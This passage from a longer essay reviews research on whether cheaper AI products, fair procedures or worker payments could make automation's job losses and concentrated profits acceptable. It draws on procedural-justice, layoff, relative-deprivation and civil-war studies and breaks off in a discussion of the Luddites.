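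Expectations about AI's effect on work showed signs of a political divide. In *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) describe a large group of "Substituters", who expect AI to replace workers and increase inequality, and a slightly smaller group of "Complementers", who expect it to make workers more productive. Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic. However, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

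Even this newer work describes opinion before AI agents were widely used. In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) announced a two-year project to track how Americans' beliefs about AI at work change. Until the results are published, we do not know whether price cuts still matter as much to people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs.

### Whether cheaper AI could buy acceptance

Cheaper products could probably make automation somewhat more acceptable, but it is less clear that they would make people accept the fortunes of those who own it. Lower prices might help because people think it fair for a firm to share its savings, or simply because people like paying less, which would be self-interest rather than a judgment about fairness. One of Kahneman and colleagues' stories suggests that sharing matters to people even when they gain nothing from it. In the story, a shop auctioned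 its last Cabbage Patch doll, a popular toy, just before Christmas. The auction seemed unfair to 74% of respondents, but to only 21% when the money went to UNICEF.

Customers must also believe that the savings will reach them. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that a significant part of the public expects AI to do widespread harm to consumers. People who expect this may dismiss a promise of lower prices. A falling price for one service is also easy to miss when most other prices are rising.

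Cheap AI is poor compensation for people who lose their jobs. Suppose a household earns and spends $60,000 a year, and its income falls to $45,000. If a tenth of its spending goes on things that AI could make cheaper, making them all free would save $6,000 and leave the household $9,000 short. Housing, food and energy prices would have to fall to make up the rest. Paying workers directly may do more to gain their support. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), which describes an Amazon-sponsored survey, reports that the prospect of financial incentives improved workers' views of automation, while the prospect of more say in how firms use it had no significant effect.

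People also get used to free services, which makes it harder to start charging for them. *What Makes a Price Fair?* shows in experiments that buyers used to low prices are less likely to think high prices fair. A free AI assistant may win some gratitude at first, but once people expect it to be free, keeping it free wins no further gratitude, and they see charging for it as a loss. Companies can soften this reaction by presenting the low price as a discount. In a survey by Kahneman and colleagues, 71% of respondents called it unfair for a car dealer to add $200 to the list price during a shortage, but only 42% called it unfair for the dealer to withdraw a $200 discount.

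## Whether a fair procedure makes people accept a loss

Lower prices and payments to workers change what people get out of automation. A firm or a government can also change how it makes decisions about automation, by giving notice, holding hearings or putting the question to a vote. This usually costs less than compensation, so owners would benefit greatly if people accepted a loss because they thought the process was fair.

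### Control, voice and respect

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began modern research on procedural fairness with studies of legal disputes, which they published as a book in 1975. They distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence before someone decides, from decision control, a say in the decision itself. A defendant who calls witnesses before a judge has process control but no decision control. Employees whose managers hear them out before automating the department also have process control but no decision control.

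Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, revisits a later article in which Thibaut and Walker divided disputes into cognitive conflicts, about what is true, and conflicts of interest, about who gets what. They thought a neutral third party with full control was best at finding the truth, but that disputants should control how their case is presented in conflicts of interest. AI raises both kinds of dispute. Whether a model can do a bookkeeper's work reliably is mostly a question of fact, but how to divide the savings is a conflict of interest that expert findings about the model's accuracy can't settle.

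In 1980, Gerald Leventhal and two colleagues proposed a longer list of six criteria for a fair procedure. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) sets out these criteria, and the table applies them to a firm that replaces staff with AI.

| Criterion | What it could require of the firm |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rules decide who goes in every department |
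| Absence of self-interest | The managers who choose do not earn bonuses for cutting staff |
| Accuracy | The firm tests whether the software can really do the work |
| Correctability | Staff can appeal |
| Representation | The firm takes account of everyone the decision affects |
| Ethics | Managers do not lie about their plans or spy on staff |

Other researchers added that people want an adequate explanation and want whoever carries out the decision to treat them with respect.

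Researchers have two main accounts of why people value a say. In Thibaut and Walker's instrumental account, people want a say because it may get them a better result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that people also care about their standing in a group. In their account, people take being heard as a sign that the group respects them and a refusal to listen as an insult, whatever the result.

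In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment that tested these accounts against each other. Students worked on a scheduling task towards a goal set by the experimenter. Some had no say in the goal. Others gave their opinion before the experimenter set it. A third group gave their opinion after hearing the goal, knowing that their opinion would not change it. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, which fits the instrumental account. But students who spoke afterwards, with no hope of influencing the goal, still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did. Both accounts therefore seem partly right, at least for students with little at stake.

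### Why procedure matters more to losers

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed results from 45 separate samples and found that procedure and outcome usually interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other. As an invented example, suppose employees rate their commitment to a firm out of 10. Those who get a raise might answer 8 whether or not they thought the procedure was fair. Those who get a pay cut might answer 6 if they thought it was fair and 3 if they thought it was unfair. The fair procedure would then increase commitment by three points among employees whose pay was cut, with no effect on those who got a raise.

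One explanation, from Robert Folger's referent cognitions theory, is that people resent a loss only if they can imagine a better result and think that what happened instead was unjustified. A fair procedure makes them less likely to think the loss was unjustified, even though they still lose.

The pattern extends to some behaviour as well as opinions. Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe an experiment by Jerald Greenberg in which 102 students did clerical work for fair or unfairly low pay and had a chance to steal money. They stole most when the low pay was poorly justified or they were treated insensitively. A survey of 229 white-collar workers whose employers had made major changes found the same pattern for theft and kickbacks, and for hostile acts such as threats, but not for acts such as assault.

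Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect in their review because the studies measured very different things, so readers can tell little about the size of the effect from how consistently it appears. They also list several studies that found no interaction between procedure and outcome, and a few in which outcomes mattered more when the procedure was fair. In most of the field studies, the same people rated the procedure, the outcome and their employer, and someone angry about one may well mark down all three.

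### Evidence from layoffs

Layoffs are the closest available comparison to automation, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld cover several studies of them. In one, researchers questioned 218 people queueing to apply for unemployment benefits. They measured procedure by how much advance notice people had received, and outcome by how generous people thought their former employer's severance pay and other help were. Support for government regulation of layoffs was strongest among people who had received short notice and thought the help was stingy. This is the most relevant result for backlash, because these people wanted a law that would bind other employers too.

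Two other layoff studies concern people who kept their jobs. Among 597 retail store employees, a clear explanation for the layoffs increased commitment to the company more when employees thought it would look after them poorly if they were laid off too. Among 150 bank employees, the way managers treated people had a greater effect on commitment when the layoffs were severe. Employees who stay also see how a company handles layoffs caused by automation, and they may have good reason to think they are next.

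Explanations can also redirect blame. One study surveyed 356 unionised factory workers whose management had blamed the union for layoffs. Workers who believed this were less committed to the union, especially where the layoffs were severe. An employer who persuades staff that foreign competition or technology forced the cuts may therefore avoid resentment without treating anyone more fairly.

Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000), in *The winding road from employee to complainant*, interviewed 996 people who had recently been fired or laid off. How people felt the employer had treated them at the end and how much they expected to win best predicted whether they considered or filed a legal claim for wrongful termination. Follow-up interviews with 163 of them four months later indicated that the feelings came before the claims and were not a justification added afterwards. The result gives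 some support to each side of the main question, because both treatment and money mattered, and workers who felt badly treated had less reason to file a claim if they had no prospect of winning.

Most of the employers in the layoff studies could probably say that business was bad. A profitable firm that tells workers honestly that its software will raise profits has given them an explanation, but it has also admitted to gaining at their expense. That honesty could make their reaction worse, though none of the studies tests this.

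A fair procedure can also harm the person who loses. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues found that it makes people's view of themselves depend more on the result, because they take the result as a judgment of their merits. Workers who lose their jobs after a careful and open comparison with an AI system may resent the firm less but think worse of themselves. That would make protest less likely, but few people would consider it a good outcome.

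### The case that results matter more

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) is the most serious challenge to this research. It reports 28 experiments that varied both how a decision was made and whether people got the result they wanted.

In 19 of them, participants read about a public decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. They gave their own preference, then learned who had decided (voters in a referendum, elected politicians or expert officials) and what they had decided. The other nine took place in school classes. The researchers gave each class about $290, and either the students or someone on their behalf decided whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. Everyone then rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

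In all 28 experiments, getting the preferred result affected acceptance more than the procedure did. The broadest survey, of 1,001 Swedish adults, concerned a local ban on begging, then a heated national issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance was 0.416 higher among people who got the result they wanted. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council raised acceptance by only 0.024, which was not statistically significant.

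The calculation behind these figures shows why earlier researchers could reach a different conclusion. Esaiasson and colleagues split each effect into an indirect part, which works by changing how fair people think the procedure was, and a direct part:

effect of procedure = A × B + E

effect of result = C × B + D

A is how much the referendum raised perceived fairness (0.123), and C is how much a welcome result raised it (0.258). B is the link from perceived fairness to acceptance (0.467). E and D are the direct effects of procedure (−0.034) and result (0.295). This gives

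0.123 × 0.467 − 0.034 ≈ 0.02

0.258 × 0.467 + 0.295 ≈ 0.42.

Surveys taken after a decision will find that people who think the procedure was fair are much more willing to accept the result. But liking the result raised perceived fairness twice as much as holding a referendum did. Improving the actual procedure raised perceived fairness a little and acceptance hardly at all.

Arnesen (2017) reports a similar result from survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*. People who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than people who had wanted something else.

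Esaiasson and colleagues counted a result as favourable if it matched what the person wanted, for whatever reason. Someone might oppose a congestion charge because it costs them money, or because they think it hurts poor drivers. The experiments therefore show that results affect acceptance more than procedures do, but they don't establish whether self-interest matters more than fairness. People who reject an AI fortune after a properly conducted vote might do so because they think the distribution is unjust.

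### Weighing the two bodies of research

Esaiasson and colleagues also found no sign of the interaction that Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe. The disagreement probably arises partly because the studies covered different ranges of procedures. Choosing between a referendum, an elected council and an expert agency may change little because all three are respectable ways to decide, whereas most people would object to losing a job without notice or explanation. Avoiding an obvious abuse may therefore increase acceptance more than refining a decent process. In one of the classroom experiments, organisers who favoured the losing side made some classes vote again. Students accepted the decision more readily, by 0.135, when the organisers stayed neutral. This was the largest effect of procedure in any of the classroom experiments, although the result of the vote still mattered more (0.249).

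The stakes differed too. Students in the classroom experiments had roughly $14 each at stake, and most of the other participants were imagining a decision. The layoff studies were more realistic because they surveyed people whose own jobs or workplaces were involved. But they mostly measured what people thought of the procedure, which can make procedure look more powerful than it is, as the Swedish calculation shows. The Swedish experiments are better evidence about what a government would gain by changing how it decides. The workplace studies are still the better guide to how an employer should carry out a layoff, especially where laboratory experiments with assigned procedures agree with them.

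### Being heard without being heeded

The experiment in which students spoke after the decision can be read as a warning. If people feel better treated when they give an opinion that cannot change the decision, an employer could make workers feel better treated by holding hearings on a plan it has already signed. Esaiasson and colleagues quote the legal scholar Robert MacCoun, who thought that people's preference for fair procedures left them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

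Such hearings may also backfire. In early experiments, Folger and his colleagues described a frustration effect, in which people who had a say and then got a bad result were sometimes less satisfied than people who had no say at all. This seemed to happen especially when they learned that others also thought the result was unfair. Workers who lose their jobs to automation can easily talk to each other about it, so any reassurance from an empty consultation may not last long.

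People who lose may not believe they were heard, even when they were. In a separate survey experiment and case study, Esaiasson and co-authors found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, provided people believed the politicians had paid attention. But those who disliked the decision found this very hard to believe.

Trust in the decision-maker also matters. Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship*, surveyed employees in four studies in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, and ran an experiment. Employees who trusted management reacted especially badly when both the result and the procedure were poor, so either a good result or a fair procedure prevented the worst reaction. Employees who distrusted management reacted especially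 well only when both were good. A fair procedure could therefore soften a loss for people who trust their employer but do little for those who don't.

### Who should decide about AI

Few Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in November and December 2025, only 15% said they did, compared with 43% for independent experts, 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies and 19% for state and local government. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published these findings in June 2026 as the first results of a survey series called the Anthropic Public Record. The company has an interest in the subject, but this result is unfavorable to its industry.

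About 71% of the same respondents thought government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Many people must therefore want government involved without trusting it much, and that distrust also affects plans for government to distribute AI's gains. When asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Both give outsiders a way to correct a company's decisions, which is one of Leventhal's criteria. The 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution more, including AI companies, but their support for government involvement, at 74%, was nearly the same as everyone else's.

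If the findings about employees carry over to the public, a company that only 15% of people trust would gain little by consulting them about a plan that leaves them worse off. It would need to offer them a better result as well. But the survey asked about decisions on AI in general, not about who should divide the profits.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared what people want from AI rules with whom they want to make them. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States chose between pairs of imaginary plans. Plans that put safety before innovation won 12 percentage points more often than those that did the reverse. Plans that gave authority to governments had an advantage about a quarter as large over plans that let companies regulate themselves, and for AI in the workplace people had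 no clear preference between the two. This resembles the Swedish finding that people care more about what is decided than about who decides, although this survey tested the aims of plans rather than their results.

Some reformers would give the decision to a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Two of the Swedish experiments compared representatives chosen by lot with elected ones, and the difference had no significant effect on acceptance in either. The comparison does not test what an assembly's discussions might add, such as a proposal that more people like. But nearly everyone affected by the decision will not take part, and to them the assembly is another body deciding on their behalf. If the assembly recommends a tax on AI profits and the government ignores it, the process could also produce the frustration that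 Folger described.

Worker consultation resembles another of the classroom experiments, in which an outside expert decided how to spend the money and students either could or could not discuss it first. Discussion raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.166 but raised acceptance by only 0.015, a statistically insignificant amount. Getting the result they preferred raised students' acceptance by 0.177. The experiment had only 118 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from discussion. Its result is consistent with the Amazon-sponsored survey, in which the prospect of money improved workers' views of automation but the prospect of more say did not. Consultation would have a better chance of raising acceptance if it changed the plan, for instance by replacing layoffs with retraining or a share of the savings, though workers would then be responding partly to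 a better result.

### From single decisions to a whole economy

The best evidence that procedures matter comes from courts, police and workplaces. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review includes studies of people who had been through arbitration hearings or dealt with the police, and fair treatment mattered most to those who got a bad outcome. In all these settings, someone with authority makes a decision about a particular person, who can see how it was made.

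Automation across an economy often involves no such decision. If 10,000 firms each stop hiring junior staff, a graduate may look for work for a year even though no firm dismissed her, gave her a hearing or owed her an explanation. A national vote on taxing AI companies would be a definite decision, but it would affect millions of people at once. Esaiasson and colleagues raise the possibility that procedure matters less for such collective policies than for decisions that a planning office or the police make about one person.

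The size of the loss could also differ. A retail worker who loses a job in an ordinary downturn can usually look for similar work elsewhere, but someone whose occupation has disappeared can't, so three months' notice would help them much less. Nobody knows whether a respectful explanation still softens resentment when the loss is permanent and the former employer is making record profits.

Esaiasson and colleagues measured acceptance of single decisions, but they acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over the years. A government that treated people fairly through several rounds of layoffs might then be trusted more when it announced an unpopular decision. It would have to start early, because the evidence on trust suggests that fair treatment helps authorities least when people already distrust them.

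Procedures may also prevent unrest by giving people somewhere to take a complaint. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, found that expecting bias from an authority outside one's own group affects both whether people accept its decisions and whether they intend to protest. People who think a court or regulator is on the other side may not take their complaints there. English textile workers began breaking machines after they lost legal means of redress. A tribunal that sometimes ruled against an AI company could help prevent unrest even if many of the people who lost their cases remained angry.

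## Why people can gain and still feel worse off

People may resent where a government's or firm's decisions leave them even when nobody objects to how those decisions were made. Suppose automation doubles a country's output from 100 to 200, raising workers' income from 50 to 55 and owners' income from 50 to 145. Both groups have gained, workers by 10% and owners by 190%, but the workers' share of output has fallen from 50% to 27.5%.

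Whether the workers feel better off depends on what they compare their 55 with. They have 5 more than last year, but they are now 90 behind the owners, who used to have the same amount. If they had expected to keep half of whatever the country produced, they have 45 less than the 100 they expected.

### Comparison with others and with expectations

Relative deprivation can arise from either of the last two comparisons, and researchers have often confused them. The British sociologist W. G. Runciman, in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966), mainly studied how people compare themselves with others. The American political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, in *Why Men Rebel* (1970), studied the gap between what people get and what they had come to expect.

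Either kind of dissatisfaction can occur alone. If the owners' income had also risen to only 55, workers would have no reason to envy them but might still be angry that their own income hadn't doubled as they expected. If workers had expected to stay at 50, then 55 would be a pleasant surprise, and only comparing themselves with the owners could make them unhappy with it.

In *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, Pettigrew (2015) defines people as relatively deprived only if they make a comparison, conclude that they or their group are worse off, and resent this as unfair. Workers who know about the owners' 145 and think the owners earned it are not relatively deprived, so whether inequality causes resentment depends partly on what people think each group deserves.

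People's satisfaction also depends on whom they compare themselves with. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer introduced this idea to explain surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. Military policemen were rarely promoted, but they were more satisfied with their chances than men in the Air Corps, where promotion was fast. Stouffer argued that soldiers compared themselves with the men around them, and an airman who missed out knew many others who had moved up. By the same reasoning, an accountant who loses her job to AI may compare herself less with the founder of the AI company than with the colleague who kept his job. A huge fortune may cause little resentment if its owner seems too remote for comparison.

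### Perceived and actual inequality

People react to the inequality they think exists, which may be very different from the actual level. In *Misperceiving Inequality* (2018), Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman used an international survey that showed people five diagrams of a society, ranging from a small elite above a mass of poor people to a society with most people near the top. Respondents picked the diagram that best fitted their own country's incomes only 29% of the time, while random guessing would have given 20%. Demand for redistribution and reports of conflict between rich and poor correlated with perceived inequality, not with actual inequality.

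This does not prove that perceptions cause the conflict, since people who already see the rich and poor as enemies may exaggerate the gap between them. But it suggests that a fall in the workers' share to 27.5% might go unnoticed for years if it appeared only in the national accounts. It also means that a government could reduce inequality and get no credit for it.

### The tunnel effect

Other people's success can also make those left behind happier, at least for a while. Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, compare this to a traffic jam in a tunnel where both lanes go the same way. When one lane starts to move, drivers stuck in the other cheer up because they expect to move soon too. If their own lane stays stuck, they begin to suspect foul play, and eventually some illegally cross into the moving lane.

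The tunnel effect is the initial pleasure people feel when they see others getting ahead. In an early example, a 1961 survey in the slums of Rio de Janeiro, nearly half of the residents said their situation had got worse over five years, and three in ten said it was much the same. Yet most thought the growth of industry had benefited people like them, mainly because friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found jobs.

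Rothschild's mathematical appendix shows how this patience can run out. In his model, a worker's income stays the same while the owners' income grows. The change in the worker's well-being after t years is

D(t) = g t (β + γη e^(−ht)).

Here g is the growth rate of the owners' income, and β is the worker's direct feeling about the owners' wealth, which is negative if the worker is envious. The worker gives future income a weight of γ and at first expects to share in the owners' gains to a degree η. This expectation fades at rate h.

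In an invented example, g is 0.10, β is −0.1, γη is 0.5 and h is 0.2. The worker feels steadily better for about three years, although their own pay has not changed. The feeling then declines, returns to its starting level about eight years from the start, and keeps falling. If hope fades twice as fast, the decline begins after about a year and a half, and the worker feels worse off than at the start after four years. Faster growth in the owners' income does not change these dates, but it makes both the early rise and the later fall larger.

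Hirschman and Rothschild stress that hope can turn to anger without any event to trigger it. A government that mistakes hope for lasting consent may therefore get no warning. AI companies could make the same mistake if they concluded from several quiet years that the public had accepted their profits.

### What shortens people's patience

The tunnel effect depends on people seeing those who get ahead as similar to themselves. If one ethnic group, religion or region gets most of the gains, the others are likely to suspect exploitation almost from the start. The same is true when foreigners own the growing industries, because local people have less reason to expect a share. This could be a problem in the many countries that will buy AI from American or Chinese companies. French or Kenyan workers may find it harder than Californians to believe that a Californian company's success will benefit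 them.

People's patience also depends on why they think others got ahead. They have little if they suspect favouritism, but if they put the success down to chance, they can hope to be lucky next time. This is compatible with the spectator experiments, in which people thought a lucky winner less deserving than a productive one, because the spectators were judging a finished contest and people in the tunnel are still waiting for the next one. Luck in AI would be easier to tolerate if new companies kept overtaking old ones than if an early lead became permanent. Hirschman and Rothschild expect tolerance to fall as a few large companies come to dominate an economy, because those left out stop seeing their exclusion as temporary bad luck.

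People can also be patient because they have hope for their children. If firms that use AI hire fewer juniors, parents may lose this hope even while their own jobs are safe.

Hirschman and Rothschild describe societies where the tunnel effect never begins because people believe that wealth is limited and one group's gain must soon be another's loss. People there may look envious when they are really worried. Automation can give workers a good reason to think this way. When an insurer announces record profits after replacing its claims staff with AI, claims staff at other insurers learn that their own jobs are at risk.

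Those who promise AI abundance ask people to see owners' gains as a sign that everyone will gain later. Most Americans do not seem to believe this, since they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Their hostility may therefore come more from fear of loss than from lost patience.

When people believe the promise, it may keep them calm for a few years, but it also raises the standard they will judge the result by. In the opening example, a worker who had been told to expect nothing would be pleased with 55, while one who had been told to expect half of the new wealth would feel cheated. Small early payments might keep people patient for longer than large promises about the distant future, because the payments would give them some evidence that their own situation was improving.

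China shows that people can tolerate rising inequality for a long time, but not that they would do so without income gains. Developing Economics' *Revisiting Hirschman's Tunnel Effect and Its Relevance for China* (2018) describes Chinese people as generally satisfied with rising inequality after decades of development. But most Chinese incomes had also been growing quickly, so few people had seen their own incomes stagnate while others got ahead.

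### Downturns after long improvement

James Davies, an American social scientist, argued in 1962 that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp downturn. This is known as the J-curve, because a graph of living standards would look like a J lying on its side. Expectations keep rising after incomes stop, and the gap between the two causes anger. Davies's examples included Dorr's Rebellion in Rhode Island in the 1840s, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. The theory would predict more unrest from AI if wages rose for ten years and then collapsed than if they had never risen.

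Later researchers were sceptical of the J-curve. Studying only cases where a revolution happened cannot show how often the same pattern of incomes occurs without one. Pettigrew describes two studies that each followed one place through good and bad years. David Snyder and Charles Tilly examined collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 and found no support for the J-curve. The other study found no relationship between unemployment and deaths from political violence in Northern Ireland from 1922 to 1985.

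These results are evidence against using economic conditions to predict unrest, but they are weaker evidence about resentment. Unemployment rates do not measure what people expected or whether they felt cheated, and Davies regretted having to rely on such crude measures instead of interviews. His theory could therefore still be right, but it is not a sound basis for forecasting when an AI boom will turn violent.

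### How well resentment predicts action

The best summary of the studies that did question individuals is *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, by Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues. They found more than 860 studies that seemed relevant and combined the results of the 210 that measured relative deprivation properly, which covered 186,073 people.

The average correlation between relative deprivation and its supposed effects, including protest, prejudice, crime and poor health, was only 0.14 across separate samples, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It rose to 0.23 in the best tests, which used reliable questions, asked about resentment or unfairness, and matched the kind of deprivation to the kind of effect. If half of a population felt deprived and half protested, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that about 62% of the deprived protested, compared with 38%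 of the others.

Matching mattered because people can feel that they personally have been deprived or that their group has, a distinction Runciman also drew. Someone who feels personally deprived may take a second job, drink more or steal, while someone who feels that "people like us" have lost out is more likely to join a protest. When Smith and colleagues left out the weakest measures, the correlation between deprivation and behaviour was 0.23 if both were personal or both were group-based, and 0.11 if they were mismatched. AI that replaces a few people in every office may therefore cause less protest than AI that wipes out one occupation or one town's main employer, even if the number of lost jobs is the same.

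For collective action alone, including strikes, petitions and approval of political violence, Pettigrew gives an average correlation of 0.15, rising to 0.23 in the 18 best tests. Measures that included feelings or judgements of unfairness predicted collective action no better, at 0.14, than measures of only whether people noticed a disadvantage, at 0.15, which weakens the case that a sense of unfairness drives people to act. The correlation was higher, at 0.21, in tests that measured resentment over a group's position. This suggests that a sense of unfairness does more to produce protest when people share it as a group, though there were only 23 such tests.

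Relative deprivation was somewhat more strongly correlated with the outcomes than hardship was. In 26 studies that measured both relative deprivation and income, the average correlation was 0.18 for relative deprivation and 0.12 for income. These figures are not specific to protest, and low income is only one kind of hardship.

Most of the evidence also comes from surveys that questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether the sense of unfairness came before the protest. Taking part in a protest may lead people to see their position as unfair. Correlations were about the same size in the 32 tests that followed people over time as in the rest, which is reassuring but does not rule this out.

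### The argument that opportunity decides

In the 1970s, sociologists such as Tilly, John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued instead that grievances are too common to explain revolts. McCarthy and Zald's resource mobilisation theory holds that protest depends on money, organisation and networks of supporters.

The economists Collier and Hoeffler (2004) made a similar argument about war in *Greed and grievance in civil war*. They identified 79 civil wars in 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, defining a civil war as an internal conflict with at least 1,000 combat deaths a year. They compared five-year periods in which a war broke out with periods in which none did.

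| Average | War broke out | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Income inequality (Gini) | 0.410 | 0.406 |
| Land inequality (Gini) | 0.631 | 0.641 |
| Income per person | $1,645 | $4,219 |
| Annual growth over the previous five years | −0.2% | 1.7% |
| Young men in secondary school | 30% | 44% |
| Mountainous land | 25% | 15% |
| Democracy (0 to 10) | 1.8 | 4.1 |

Inequality was almost the same before periods of war as before periods of peace, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. Poverty, however, was associated with war. Collier and Hoeffler think this is because rebels are cheaper to recruit where people have little income to give up. In the Russian civil war, for example, peasant soldiers deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter, because they could earn more at harvest time.

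The table also shows less democracy before wars, and a lack of democracy could be a grievance. But when Collier and Hoeffler tested the explanations against each other, political and social conditions explained little compared with economic ones.

By this reasoning, mass unemployment from AI could make unrest more likely without making anyone angrier, since people with no job to lose give up less by joining a rebellion. A state with plenty of money and AI surveillance could make unrest less likely, no matter how unfair people thought the new AI fortunes were.

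### Inequality between groups

Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge that low income could itself be read as a grievance, so their strongest results do not clearly separate opportunity from hardship, or hardship from a sense of injustice.

Another is that they measured the wrong kind of inequality. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) argues that the Gini coefficient and the usual index of ethnic diversity miss important aspects of political exclusion and economic inequality. Suppose that in two countries, half the people earn 10 and half earn 30. In the first, two equal-sized ethnic groups each have as many rich members as poor ones. In the second, everyone in one group earns 10 and everyone in the other earns 30. Both countries have a Gini coefficient of 0.25, but the second has a ready-made basis for a grievance movement.

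In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) tested whether this kind of inequality leads to war, using data on 733 politically relevant ethnic groups in 155 countries. They estimated each group's wealth by laying a map of where it lived over a map of economic output. In highly unequal countries, groups that were much poorer or much richer than the national average fought more often than groups near the average, even after the researchers controlled for exclusion from political power. In Yugoslavia, the Albanians of Kosovo were among the poorest groups, and the Slovenes and Croats were among the richest. Members of a rich group may resent paying for everyone else, so heavy taxes on a region that hosts AI companies could create a grievance there too.

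Cederman and colleagues measured inequality rather than grievance, so their finding shows that the conditions for resentment are associated with war, not that resentment caused it. Their wealth map covered only 1990 and was unreliable for countries with poor statistics, such as Myanmar. In a follow-up, *Triangulating horizontal inequality* (2015), Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann acknowledge that the link between inequality and war remained controversial, partly because group wealth is hard to measure.

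Still, the finding weakens the claim that grievances are too common to explain anything. If grievance differs between groups and countries, it can help explain why only some fight. Opportunity can also matter, and Pettigrew gives relative deprivation a modest role alongside the resources that movements need.

AI owners and workers are not ethnic groups, and most people do not grow up identifying as either. The comparison with ethnic groups becomes closer if the gains go mainly to one region, one ethnic group or a foreign country, because people would then already belong to a group that had lost.

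The opportunity argument also applies better to war than to backlash. Rebels need recruits, weapons and somewhere to hide, and many never get them. Opponents of a data centre can simply vote against it if the question is on the ballot, so in a democracy a grievance far too weak to start a rebellion may be enough to stop construction.

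## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

English workers two centuries ago had few of the lawful means that opponents of a data centre can use today. According to *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015), at most 3% of the population could vote. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 also restricted trade unions. Between 1811 and 1832, textile workers and farm labourers broke machines in several waves of unrest. The two most famous waves are named after mythical leaders, Ned Ludd and Captain Swing.

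If job losses and hunger explain the violence, we would expect workers to have broken the machines that took away the most jobs, and to have done so when they were poorest. If a sense of injustice explains it, we would expect them to have attacked employers who broke accepted terms and spared those who kept to them.

### What the Luddites broke

The first Luddites worked on hand-operated stocking frames, which had been in use since around 1600. Many Nottinghamshire knitters rented theirs from merchants called hosiers. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the protests began in early 1811, when knitters in the village of Arnold removed parts called jack-wires from some frames and left them in churches as security for the employers' good behaviour. They wanted fair piece rates, properly apprenticed workers, wages in cash instead of goods, and an end to "cut-ups",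 inferior goods made on wide frames. When the employers did not give way, the knitters broke about 60 frames in one night. That November, attackers destroyed all the wide frames in a hosier's house at Bulwell and left the standard ones alone. Later they also broke some standard frames that employers were running at reduced wages or with women workers.

These targets suggest anger at how employers behaved, not at machines in general. But the wide frames and low rates also threatened the knitters' incomes, so men who cared only about money might have chosen the same targets. The knitters' idea of fairness protected men who had served an apprenticeship, partly by keeping out women and untrained workers, who might have thought this unfair.

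Breaking frames also made tactical sense. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called it "collective bargaining by riot" and distinguished it from attacks on new machines that replaced labour. He cites an 1814 letter in which Nottingham's town clerk explained why knitters were striking against one firm rather than breaking frames. Most of that firm's workers owned their frames, so they could hurt it by stopping work. Most other firms controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, and the clerk thought destroying those frames was perhaps the best way to put pressure on the firms.

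In Yorkshire and Lancashire, the Luddites of 1812 mainly attacked machines that replaced workers. Yorkshire croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand, broke shearing frames that did part of their job, and Lancashire crowds attacked power looms. The threat to jobs is enough to explain why they chose these machines.

Hobsbawm's examples from other trades also support the material explanation, since workers who lost nothing seem to have tolerated the owners' gains. New methods greatly increased coalminers' output between the early eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, and mine owners presumably profited. Miners had a reputation for rioting, but Hobsbawm found no important movement among them against these methods, which did not change the position of the men who cut the coal. Printers accepted power presses with little trouble after 1815 but later resisted typesetting machines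 that threatened to downgrade them.

### The moral economy

In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson wanted to rescue the Luddites from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He argued that their hopes made sense in terms of their own experience, even if their trades were dying. In a 1971 article on eighteenth-century food riots, he used the term *moral economy* for the popular standards behind the riots.

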